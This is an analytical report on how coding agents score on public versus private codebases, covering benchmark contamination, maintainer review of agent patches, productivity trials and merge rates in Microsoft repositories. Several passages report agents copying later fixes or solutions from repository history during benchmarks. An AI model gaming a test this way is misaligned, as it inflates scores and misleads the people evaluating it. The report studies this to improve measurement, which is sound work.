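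SWE-bench Pro's public tasks come from projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect this to discourage companies from training on the code, but it doesn't prevent them. OpenAI's probe found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro, though it was rarer and less severe than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete gold patch. The licences may have helped, but SWE-bench Pro's patches are also much longer, which makes them harder to reproduce in full.

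OpenAI now favours benchmarks that experienced developers write from scratch. Newly written solutions can't be in the training data at first, but they take a lot of work to produce and can end up there once they are public. If the tasks use existing projects, models also still have what they learned about those projects in training. Rewriting only the task description helps less. In SWE Atlas, experts wrote new descriptions but kept the existing reference code, so Scale Labs compared the agents' solutions with it. The agents' tests typically shared only about 10% of their added lines with the reference tests. This is evidence against word-for-word copying, but a model could still have remembered the general approach.

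Another option is to remove suspicious tasks after the test. Scale Labs reports that Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.7's headline scores on three SWE-bench versions. But a search for similar code can miss a remembered idea and can flag short fixes that any good programmer would write.

Private code removes all three advantages, as long as the model's developer hasn't trained on it. Models will still know the public libraries the code uses. Outsiders also have a harder time checking private tasks for bad tests or vague descriptions. Because all three advantages disappear together, a lower score on private code doesn't show which one mattered, or whether the tasks were harder.

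### How much of a public–private gap could be familiarity?

The disguise experiment suggests that familiarity raises scores on SWE-bench Verified by roughly 6 to 11 points, excluding the model that attempted only the most contaminated tasks. Familiarity could explain most of a 10-point gap between scores on public and private code, but probably less than half of a 25-point gap. The effect may be smaller on SWE-bench Pro, where contamination seems rarer. These estimates assume that agents can't retrieve the fixes. If they can, copying alone could create a 16-point gap.

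A better test would be to disguise both the public and the private code and run the same agent on each, with and without the disguise. The model has never seen the private code, so any drop in its score on that code would come from the disguise making the code harder to read. If scores fell by 10 points on public code and 3 points on private code, familiarity would account for about 7 points of the public drop. Researchers could then add newly written tasks of similar difficulty to the public projects, to separate knowledge of the project from memory of specific fixes.

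A company may be able to make up for some of the missing project knowledge by giving agents notes like Meta's. Those notes improved a simple agent's results on Harvest about as much as renaming lowered agents' results on SWE-bench Verified.

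## How do agents score on private company code?

In 2026, the best agents scored between 39% and 95% in five tests on private company code. Meta, Snowflake and the data company Databricks built tests from their own code. Gaba, Mathur and colleagues describe the Databricks test in *Benchmarking Coding Agents on Databricks' Multi-Million Line Codebase*. Deng and colleagues included private tasks from 18 startups in SWE-bench Pro. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents ten tasks from codebases the company licensed from other businesses.

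| Test | Source of the code | Tasks | Model | Score | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-SWE | Several companies | 10 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 38.8% | Average of eight attempts |
| SWE-bench Pro, commercial set | 18 startups | 276 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 51.5% | One attempt |
| Harvest | Meta | 132 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2% | Average of three attempts |
| Databricks' benchmark | Databricks | Not reported | Claude Opus 4.8 | 87% | Tasks passed, attempts not reported |
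| SnowPR | Snowflake | 65 | Claude Opus 5 | 95.4% | At least one pass in three attempts |

Each row gives the best agent's score, except the Databricks row, which gives the score for Claude Opus 4.8, one of several models Databricks put in its top group.

Scaffold choice probably explains little of this range. Snowflake ran Claude Opus 5 in four scaffolds and found about the same pass rate in each. Gaba and colleagues also found that switching scaffolds could more than double the cost of a task while the quality stayed the same.

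### Older models and repeated attempts

Agents did much worse on private code two years ago. Rondon and colleagues collected 178 bugs that Google's engineers fixed in the summer of 2024. They left out fixes of 150 lines or more, reports with screenshots, and bugs whose tests required a name or message that nobody could infer. Their agent, Passerine, used Gemini 1.5 Pro and had five commands: read a file, search the code, edit a file, run tests, and finish. It tried each bug 20 times, with up to 25 steps per attempt.

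| Type of bug | Bugs | At least one patch passed the tests | At least one patch was equivalent to the real fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by people | 78 | 25.6% | 17.9% |
| Reported by machines | 100 | 73% | 43% |
| – Memory, threading and similar errors | 50 | 78% | 62% |
| – Tests that depend on their order | 50 | 68% | 24% |

Three of the researchers judged equivalence by reading the patches. The tests were most misleading for the order-dependent bugs. Each of those bug reports gives one order in which a test fails, and a patch passes if the test no longer fails in that order, even if it still fails in another.

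A current model would probably do much better than Passerine did. Passerine ran no tests in 66% of its failed attempts to fix human-reported bugs, while the agents in BOBA-Bench ran tests before 97% of their submissions.

Passerine's scores also depend on its making 20 attempts at each bug. It produced a passing patch for 20 of the 78 human-reported bugs, so between 20 and 400 of its 1,560 attempts succeeded, a single-attempt success rate of 1.3% to 25.6%. That rate matters to a developer who asks an agent for a fix once, and to a team that has no test to pick out the good patch from 20 candidates.

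Snowflake's 95% has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its best agent solved 62 of 65 tasks at least once in three attempts, so between 62 and 186 of its 195 attempts passed (32% to 95%). The agent's pass rate per attempt is probably towards the top of that range, because 80% of attempts at Java tasks passed across all the agents Snowflake tested.

The model's age and the number of attempts can't explain the whole gap between Snowflake's and Specific Labs' results, though. Both used models that were current in September 2026. About 80% of single attempts at Snowflake's Java tasks passed, compared with 38.8% for the best agent in Real-SWE, which still leaves a gap of about 40 points.

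### Public and private tasks in SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro allows a closer comparison because it has both public and private tasks, with similar environments and descriptions. In the current version of the paper, the best public score is 43.6% and the best commercial score is 17.8%. Deng and colleagues take this gap as a sign of how hard company codebases are to navigate. But much of it probably comes from the limits on the agents, as GPT-5's public scores suggest:

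- 23.3% in Deng and colleagues' first version. This matches a later figure for medium reasoning effort with at most 50 turns and $2 per task.
- 25.9% with high reasoning effort under the same limits.
- 36.3% in initial runs that Deng and colleagues posted later, with high effort, 250 turns and no cost limit.
- 41.8% in the current version, apparently also with the looser limits.

More reasoning raised scores by only 2.6 points, while looser limits seem to have raised them by up to 16. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro (Private Dataset)* lists the commercial scores beside the older public ones, so the commercial runs probably had the tighter limits. The table assumes they did when comparing the two sets.

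| Model | Public, tight limits | Commercial | Drop | Public, looser limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 points | 41.8% |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 23.3% | 14.9% | 8.4 points | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 points | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 points | 42.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 points | – |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 points | – |

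The 34-point gap between Claude Sonnet 4's 42.7% on public code and 9.1% on private code overstates the drop, because its public score alone differs by 25 points between the two sets of limits. With the tight limits, the six drops from public to private code average 6 points, about a third of the average public score.

Newer models do much better on the private tasks. Morph, which sells models and search tools for coding agents, copied Scale AI's leaderboards on 14 September 2026. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led the commercial set with 51.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 47.1%, the earlier Muse Spark with 44.7% and GPT-5.4 with 43.4%. Each score has a margin of error of about 6 points. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra were not listed.

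Three of the newer models ran in the same scaffold, mini-swe-agent, on both the public and commercial sets, and scored 10 to 16 points lower on the commercial one. Some of that gap may come from models copying later fixes from the public repositories' history. According to Morph, a user of the scaffold found that Claude Opus 4.6 had done this in 21 of 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks. If the commercial repositories didn't contain later fixes, copying would have raised only the public scores. The scaffold's maintainers closed the report in March 2026, but Scale AI hasn't said which version produced the leaderboard scores.

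### Descriptions and outside services

One Real-SWE task is to make an invoicing service charge the right tax. Some businesses on the platform set their own rate, some need a tax provider's rate for the buyer's address, and some collect no tax. Exempt customers never pay tax. The code must use the provider's test or live service, depending on the business's account. If the provider rejects an address, the code must report that and still issue the invoice. Once an invoice is settled, the code must file the sale with the provider. Invoices between European businesses must also show both businesses' VAT registrations.

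The agent gets all this in one paragraph and has to work out the details from the code and the services. Its environment includes both versions of the tax service and a ledger database. Other tasks involve tools such as Slack, GitHub and Kubernetes.

That paragraph contains at least eight rules. If the grader checks all of them, an agent with an independent 90% chance of following each one would pass only 43% of the time. The agent could also misread something about each outside service, such as the format of a reply.

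Specific Labs describes its instructions as slightly underspecified but says agents can reasonably discover anything the grader requires. Snowflake gives agents more information. It automatically checks that each description names the new classes and methods the hidden tests need, and its agents can use the notes and skills the company keeps for them in the repository. Gaba and colleagues rewrote each description to state the goal and any constraints, then checked every task by hand. When a test demanded exact text, they rewrote the test to accept other correct answers.

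Removing the requirements and interfaces from the task descriptions in SWE-bench Pro's public set cut two models' scores by about two-thirds. A cut of that size would take an agent from 87% to about 29%, so differences in the descriptions could account for much of the gap between the Databricks and Real-SWE scores.

All-or-nothing grading also makes tasks with many requirements look harder. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 tasks from mature enterprise repositories. Each task came with a product requirement document, which describes what a feature must do, and experts audited 750 grading criteria, about 17 per task. Most of the 11 combinations of model and scaffold scored between 52.1 and 78.1, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which completed the most tasks in full, did so for only 6 of 43 (14.0%). Agents therefore often did more than half of the work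 on tasks that all-or-nothing grading would count as failures.

### Which changes become tasks

Databricks' engineers merge thousands of changes a day. Gaba and colleagues chose recent, human-written changes that had good tests and affected only a few modules. This selection excludes much of the work that agents find difficult, such as changes spread widely across a codebase. The 87% is therefore a reasonable estimate for contained, well-tested changes at Databricks, but probably too high for all of its engineers' work.

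Snowflake looked for hard changes, and expected 43 of its 65 tasks to be hard, 19 medium and three easy. The average solution changes 262 lines in four files, about eight times as many lines as in SWE-bench, and 34 of the tasks involve two or more modules. The best agent still solved nearly all the tasks at least once.

One reason may be that people and models are poor at predicting what agents find hard. In a later round, Snowflake had a language model predict the pass rates of 51 tasks. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of only 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. A company that selects "hard" tasks this way may end up with a fairly ordinary mix of tasks.

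Snowflake also reports that 55% of attempts passed on changes that span Java and C++, compared with 80% on Java alone, and concludes that features of its monorepo make tasks hard. The comparison is weak evidence because, by Snowflake's own breakdown, only two of the 65 tasks span both languages. If 80% of attempts passed on one and 30% on the other, the average would be 55%, so a single difficult task could explain the whole difference.

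### Small samples and commercial interests

Real-SWE has the smallest sample in the table. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 31 of its 80 runs across ten tasks, GPT-6 Astra passed 27, and GPT-5.6 Sol came last of the eight models with 13. If all the tasks were equally hard, the margin of error on the top score would be about 11 points. If the model always passed some tasks and always failed others, repeating them would add no information, and the margin would be about 30 points. The true margin is probably in between. Either way, the gap of four runs, or 5 points, between the top two models is too small to show which is better.

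SnowPR's result is firmer because it covers 65 tasks, but it is still imprecise. If those tasks are treated as a random sample, solving 62 of the 65 is consistent with a true success rate of roughly 87% to 98%. Snowflake also highlighted the best of several agents, and selecting the top scorer tends to favour an agent that got lucky.

The 62 successes came from Cortex Code, a coding agent that Snowflake itself sells, running in an experimental mode that customers can't use yet. Snowflake also uses SnowPR to test Cortex Code during development, so the agent may have become unusually well suited to these tasks. This matters less for the general level of the scores, since rival scaffolds had similar pass rates with the same model.

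Specific Labs has the opposite incentive. It builds tests from private code that it licenses, and these tests are presumably worth more if companies believe agents do badly on private code. Databricks sells software for switching between models, and one of its main conclusions is that companies should use a mix of models.

### Is private code harder?

The apparent drop in agents' scores on private code depends on the benchmark. Claude Opus 5 solved 97% of SWE-bench Verified, while the best agent solved 39% of Real-SWE, a gap of nearly 60 points. Using SnowPR instead would suggest almost no drop.

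Scores on public code vary about as much. GPT-5.2 scored 50 points lower on SWE-EVO than on SWE-bench Verified, although both use public Python projects. The size of the change and the way the task is described can produce a gap that large, so a low score on private tasks doesn't show that privacy is the cause.

The comparison within SWE-bench Pro removes some of these differences, but its public and commercial tasks still come from different projects. Even within the public set, some projects are much harder for agents than others. If projects' resolve rates had a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between the average of 11 public projects and that of 18 private ones would have a standard error of 5.7 points. Chance in the choice of projects could then easily produce a gap of 6 to 10 points. All the models did worse on the commercial set, but this does little to rule out chance,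 because they all faced the same projects.

Scores on private code can also be too high. After some early results looked too good, Gaba and colleagues read the agents' logs and found that the correct solution was still in the repository's history. They then blocked the agents' access to that history. Keeping code off the internet prevents a model from memorising it, but doesn't stop an agent from copying a solution left in the repository.

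Unfamiliarity probably lowers agents' scores on private code. In the experiment that disguised SWE-bench Verified tasks, most models lost 6 to 11 points, which is similar to many of the drops on the commercial set. If unfamiliarity is the main cause of those drops, the private code may be no harder to understand than the public code for a programmer who is new to both. To test this, a company could run the same agents on tasks from its own code and from a public project in the same language, with the same filters, style of description and limits for both.

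## What happens to agents' work in large, mature repositories?

In a working project, a patch that passes the tests still needs a maintainer's approval before it can be merged.

### Would maintainers accept the patches that pass?

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified review 296 patches by five AI models and either accept each one or request changes. Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (which produces documentation) and one on pytest. Their projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. METR didn't tell them who or what had written each patch. For its main results, it sent them only patches that had passed the benchmark's tests and counted the others as rejected.

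Maintainers don't always agree about what is good enough, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human patches, all of which had been merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100%. If a model passes the tests on 60% of tasks and the maintainers accept its patch on 25%, its adjusted acceptance rate is 37% (25 ÷ 0.68), and the gap between the two rates is 23 points instead of 35.

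Across the five models, the adjusted acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions.

The adjustment may be slightly unfair to the models, because the human patches are already part of the projects and a maintainer might recognise one and accept it more readily. Pickiness about small details doesn't seem to explain the gap. The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable, and the human patches averaged about 90%. When METR counted every patch that passed the tests and was rated above 80% as a success, the models' scores were still about half of their test scores.

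The maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons. Some patches were poorly written, for example long-winded or inconsistent with the project's standards. Some broke other code, and some didn't fix the reported problem. Better tests might have caught the last two kinds of failure. Poorly written code was a particular weakness of GPT-5 compared with Anthropic's models, and most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality.

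METR's most important caveat is that the agents had no chance to revise their work. Human contributors usually get comments and try again, and an agent could probably fix many of these problems after a comment like "use the existing helper function". The results therefore show that a test score overstates how often a first attempt is ready to merge, not that agents can't meet the maintainers' standards. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally rely on, but METR told them to ignore missing tests, which made the agents look better.

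The newest model in the study came out in September 2025, and it isn't clear whether the gap has narrowed since. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. But when METR included only models that were the best available at their release, that difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

The gap also varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so pytest's larger gap could come from a stricter reviewer or from code that is harder to work in.

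### Longer changes

The human patches in that study changed about 17 lines on average. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a smaller review of much harder work, where the human patches averaged over 500 lines. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks. Fifteen came from stdlib-js, a JavaScript library with 8 million lines, and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool with 100,000 lines. The agent passed the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts. METR staff reviewed patches for 15 of the 18 tasks and found none ready to merge.

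Only four of those 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had documentation problems, three broke formatting or typing rules, and two had other quality problems. One also had a fault in its main function that the developers' tests had missed.

These patches could still have saved time. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch mergeable, while the original developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on the tasks. Using the agent would have saved time if writing the request and reading the patch took less than the difference, about 50 minutes. The estimate is very rough, since it covers four patches and METR's staff don't maintain either project.

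This review gives more detail about its two projects than the March study does about its three. Both have hundreds of contributors, and METR points out that projects of this kind need strict rules on documentation, formatting and tests. A large codebase doesn't necessarily have such strict rules, and a company team with looser ones might have accepted some of the same patches.

### Were experienced developers faster with AI?

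Most developers use an agent as an assistant, so a patch that needs some repair can still help them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this in a randomised trial at METR, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 regular contributors to large public projects, who had worked on their repositories for an average of five years. The repositories averaged 10 years old and 1.1 million lines of code.

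The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each on average. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including time spent on changes reviewers asked for.

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economics experts had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts a cut of 38%. A team that relies on its developers' impressions could therefore be wrong about whether AI speeds up their work.

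Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes and found evidence for five:

- The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they kept using it when it didn't help.
- They knew their repositories very well, which left less for AI to add.
- The repositories were large and complex.
- The AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its work.
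- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge. One developer described a line that had to stay because of an odd case of backwards compatibility, which the model had no way of knowing.

The evidence that developers' familiarity with the work contributed to the slowdown is better than the evidence that repository size did. Before each task, developers rated how much experience they had with that type of work, and AI slowed them down more on the types they knew well. One developer who was new to a Git feature said that AI had saved three hours. For repository size, Becker and colleagues rely on developers' comments and on a comparison with earlier experiments, in which AI made people 21% to 56% faster on small artificial tasks. Those experiments differed in many other ways, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the slowdown came from size.

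### What changed with newer models?

The 19% slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers, 143 repositories and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and their tasks took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time with AI (from 15% less to 9% more), and both intervals include no effect.

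METR thinks the real gains are probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the study. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI, and these are presumably the tasks where AI helps most. One developer finished none of the tasks where AI wasn't allowed. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

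*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of the same data, estimated a 6% speedup overall and a 12% speedup on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the tasks that developers held back were mostly of this kind, including them would have raised the average speedup.

The second trial does not support the idea that repository size was the main obstacle. If it had been, the new developers should have gained more from AI than the returning developers, because their projects were more varied and included smaller and younger ones. The new developers seem to have gained less, although the difference is well within the margin of error and the two groups may differ in other ways.

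### Ten months in .NET's main repository

Trials like these measure people working with AI, while deployment records show what happens to pull requests that agents write themselves. Microsoft has published a detailed account for dotnet/runtime, the codebase underlying its .NET programming platform, with 14 million lines and decades of history. The agent was GitHub's Copilot Coding Agent, which works in the cloud and opens a pull request when a maintainer asks for one. The table covers May 2025 to March 2026 and excludes pull requests that were still open.

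| Author | Merged | Closed without merging | Share merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft employees | 2,556 | 377 | 87.1% |
| Outside contributors | 1,029 | 262 | 79.7% |
| Copilot agent | 535 | 253 | 67.9% |

The maintainers chose which tasks to give the agent, so 67.9% is not its success rate on the repository's normal work. Many of the rejections also had little to do with code quality. Microsoft had a language model sort the 253 closed pull requests by cause, and it found that 112 had been abandoned or had expired without a review. Only 41 took a wrong approach, which is 5% of all the agent's merged or closed pull requests.

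But the merge rate also counts pull requests that other people helped write. Developers added their own commits to 52% of the agent's merged pull requests, while only 10% of merged human pull requests had commits from someone other than the author. About a third of the agent's decided pull requests (255 of 788) merged without any human commits. Reviewers also commented more on the agent's merged pull requests, with a median of 10 comments compared with 7 for human ones.

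Maintainers later reverted 3 of the agent's 535 merged changes (0.6%), about the same rate as for everyone else's (33 of 4,251, or 0.8%). That is reassuring about serious mistakes, but the rate leaves out many small bugs, which maintainers often fix without reverting the whole change.

Some of the agent's difficulties came from the codebase. In its first weeks it had no instructions for building the code, and a firewall stopped it from downloading the packages it needed. Maintainers merged 38% of its pull requests from before the first fixes to this setup and 69% of later ones. Microsoft attributes the increase mainly to better preparation. However, the agent opened only 24 pull requests in its first month, and the models and the choice of tasks changed afterwards, so it is uncertain how much preparation helped.

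The project also has conventions that an outsider wouldn't guess. Its tests must not check the exact wording of error messages, because the wording depends on the computer's language and the test could fail on a machine set to Japanese. Until the maintainers added instructions, the agent wrote tests that checked the wording, and it also exposed private functions to test them. Instructions couldn't help with code that only works on Windows, because the agent ran on Linux and couldn't compile or test it.

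The choice of task mattered at least as much as these problems. In this repository, the share of the agent's changes that were merged ranged from 55% for performance improvements to 85% for removing old code. It was 80% for changes of up to 10 lines and 64% for those of 101 to 500 lines, but rose to 72% for changes of more than 1,000 lines. Microsoft attributes this rise to the largest changes often being mechanical and carefully specified. In one successful case, the agent changed 112 files to remove two obsolete settings, though it searched only part of the repository until the engineer told it to search everywhere.

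### Do agents do better in small or new repositories?

Microsoft also gives figures for six other repositories over the same ten months. They allow one of the few comparisons of the same agent across codebases of very different sizes, and some of the engineers worked in more than one of these codebases.

| Repository | Description | Lines | Agent's pull requests | Share merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
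| dotnet/runtime | Core of .NET, decades old | 14,159,000 | 878 | 67.9% |
| dotnet/roslyn | Compilers, decades old | 9,509,000 | 263 | 74.7% |
| dotnet/aspnetcore | Mature web framework | 2,665,000 | 254 | 71.2% |
| microsoft/aspire | Cloud software, begun in 2023 | 2,332,000 | 1,130 | 64.8% |
| dotnet/efcore | Database queries | 1,814,000 | 129 | 69.2% |
| dotnet/extensions | Newer libraries, some for AI | 543,000 | 127 | 79.7% |
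| csharp-sdk | Connects AI models to tools, begun in 2025 | 106,000 | 182 | 77.3% |

The two smallest repositories have the highest merge rates, but the rest don't fit a simple pattern. Roslyn is the second largest and very old, yet it has the third-highest rate. Aspire is only a few years old and has the lowest. The correlation between merge rate and the logarithm of the number of lines is −0.57. With only seven repositories, chance alone would produce a correlation that strong nearly one time in five.

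Other measures show a larger contrast between the biggest repository, dotnet/runtime, and the smallest, csharp-sdk. The agent's pull requests took a median of 50 hours in dotnet/runtime and 17 hours in csharp-sdk, and developers added their own commits to 45% and 33% of them, respectively. Reviewers wrote about ten times as many comments per 100 changed lines in dotnet/runtime. Size and age may explain some of this, but csharp-sdk also implements a published specification that defines much of what the code should do. People may find the smaller repository easier too, so a fair test would compare the agent with human contributors in both.

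Russo made that kind of comparison in 280 public repositories, using pull requests by agents and people in the same projects. The variation between repositories in how long pull requests took to resolve was 1.76 times as large for agents as for people. In a repository one standard deviation slower than average, the typical wait was about 2.8 times as long as in an average one for an agent's pull request, and 2.2 times as long for a human's. The choice of repository therefore seems to matter more for agents. But codebase size and age explain almost none of the variation for agents, and some of the difference between agents and people may arise before review, because the size of agents' pull requests also varied more between repositories.

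The best evidence that older code holds agents back comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. The company's technology chief had told them to use AI to double their merged pull requests. The codebase grew from about 4 million to 6.5 million lines during the study. It combines a Ruby core begun in 2012 with newer services in TypeScript, Python and Go.

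He et al. compared each developer's monthly pull requests before and after the developer started using AI. The study used colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months to estimate what would have happened anyway. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% could be due to chance. The difference between newer and older repositories is statistically significant, and differences in skill between developers can't easily explain it, because the method follows the same people over time.

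The difference in output between newer and older repositories could still have causes other than age. The newer repositories use more modern technology, as He and colleagues point out. Developers may also know the old code better, and in METR's first trial AI helped least with familiar kinds of work. Or AI may have made it easier to start new projects. If developers then spent more of their time in new repositories, output there would rise and output in the old ones would stay flat, even if agents worked equally well in both. A company could test this last explanation by randomly allowing AI on some tasks in each kind of repository.

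### Acceptance rates across GitHub

Much larger collections of agents' pull requests exist, but most of the results provide little information about codebases. *AIDev* (2026) contains 932,791 pull requests by five agents in 116,211 public repositories, about twice as many pull requests as the first release, described in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025). Two analyses of this collection give quite different acceptance rates for the same agents. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) averages the rates for different types of task. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) includes only closed pull requests that someone other than the creator had reviewed or commented on, in projects with permissive licences.

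| Agent | *A Task-Level Evaluation* | *Comparing AI Coding Agents* |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 77.9% |
| Cursor | 67% | 74.5% |
| Claude Code | 66% | 71.9% |
| GitHub Copilot | 45% | 68.0% |

The gap between Codex and Copilot is 38 points in the first analysis and 10 in the second. One likely reason is that many pull requests never get a real review. Russo found that 58% of the merged agent pull requests in AIDev's more popular repositories were merged within six minutes of being opened. A developer who runs Codex on their own project can look at the result before opening the pull request, then merge it immediately, and it will count as an accepted change. The ranking of the agents also varies. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that Claude Code's pull requests were the most likely to be merged, although its lead over Codex could be due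 to chance.

More recent data have the same problem. Amplifying, which tracks the use of AI coding tools, counted 115,560 pull requests by the Copilot agent between August and October 2026, of which 68.2% were merged. Only 4.2% of the merged ones had a recorded review on GitHub. The merge rate is almost identical to the agent's 67.9% in dotnet/runtime, where maintainers debated most changes at length. Similar merge rates can therefore reflect very different standards, so a team shouldn't use a merge rate from public projects to predict what its own reviewers will accept.

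### Who reviews the extra code?

Agents can produce code faster than people can read it. An engineer who is among Microsoft's heaviest users of the Copilot agent opened nine pull requests from a phone during a flight. He estimated that colleagues would need five to nine hours to review them, and three were still open a week later.

He and his colleagues measured the same pressure across a whole company. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The company coped mainly by using AI to review code. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews also became less likely to include comments. The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer commented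 fell from 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half.

Agents may not be the only reason that some pull requests go without human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and typically about 8 points fewer of those that did. The gap disappears when the analysis is weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people, whose work gets less review, account for much of the gap.

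The drop in human review hasn't obviously lowered quality so far. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change. These checks would catch a sudden rise in broken code, but He and colleagues note that they miss outages, hidden defects and code that gradually becomes harder to maintain.

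Some mistakes may not show up in such figures for years. About two-thirds of the lines that the Copilot agent added to dotnet/runtime were tests, and Microsoft warns that agents sometimes write tests that treat an existing bug as the correct behaviour. Such a test passes, so nobody has a reason to revert it until a developer fixes the bug and the test wrongly fails.

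## How can a team measure how close a benchmark is to its own work?

A benchmark can match one team's work well and another's badly, so it makes little sense to ask whether it is realistic in general. A team can instead describe the benchmark and its own recent work in the same terms and measure how far apart they are.

In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) compared benchmark tasks with real requests at JetBrains, which makes code editors. They sorted about 14,000 messages that developers had sent to the company's coding agent. Bug fixes made up 25.9% of the messages, compared with 39.1% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro; new features made up 18.9%, compared with 54.7%. In the other messages, developers asked for things such as explaining code, planning a change, reviewing work or running a command. The mix was different again in each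 of three public collections of coding sessions, so a team can't assume that another company's numbers match its own work.

### The distance between two mixes of work

A simple way to compare two mixes is total variation. For each kind of work, take the difference between its shares in the two mixes and ignore the sign. Then add up the differences and halve the total:

total variation = ½ × (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + …)

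The total variation between two mixes of task types is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no types in common. If a team's work is 40% bug fixes and 60% features, and a benchmark is 90% bug fixes and 10% features, the total variation is 0.5. Half of the benchmark's tasks would have to change type to match the team's work.

*Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) used this measure to compare 14,603 real requests to coding agents with 1,531 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro. Bug fixing accounted for 67.4% of the benchmark tasks but only 13.8% of the real requests that had a task type. The total variation was 0.25 for user role and 0.72 for broad task type.

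The distance of 0.72 probably overstates the gap, because about half the real requests had no task type and the calculation seems to treat "no type" as a kind of work that SWE-bench lacks. Among the requests with a type, 53.1% were programming, compared with 100% of the SWE-bench tasks, which gives a distance of 0.47.

A large distance also doesn't show that the difference affects scores. Developers in long sessions tend to reveal what they want gradually, so Slinko and colleagues split 700 SWE-bench Pro tasks into three messages each. This roughly doubled the cost of running the agents but didn't consistently change their resolve rates.

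### The Spread–Novelty–Centrality profile

A label like "bug fix" can cover both a one-line change and the rework of a module that the whole company depends on. Shayanfar and colleagues therefore describe the finished change, using seven indicators in three groups: Spread (how widely the change is distributed), Novelty (how much of it is added code) and Centrality (how connected, active and complex the affected code is).

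| Group | Indicator | How to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | Normalized entropy | −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ) ÷ log₂ n, where n is the number of changed files and pₖ is file k's share of the changed lines |
| Spread | Radius | Folders that contain a changed file, directly or further down ÷ all folders in the repository |
| Novelty | Novelty | Lines added ÷ (lines added + lines removed) |
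| Centrality | Fan-in | Imports of the affected modules by other modules ÷ all imports between the repository's modules |
| Centrality | Fan-out | Imports of other modules by the affected modules ÷ all imports between the repository's modules |
| Centrality | Churn | Commits in the past 180 days that touched any of the changed files ÷ all commits in that period |
| Centrality | Mass | Combined mass of the changed functions ÷ combined mass of all functions |

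(Mass is the same measure of a function's size and complexity as in SlopCodeBench.)

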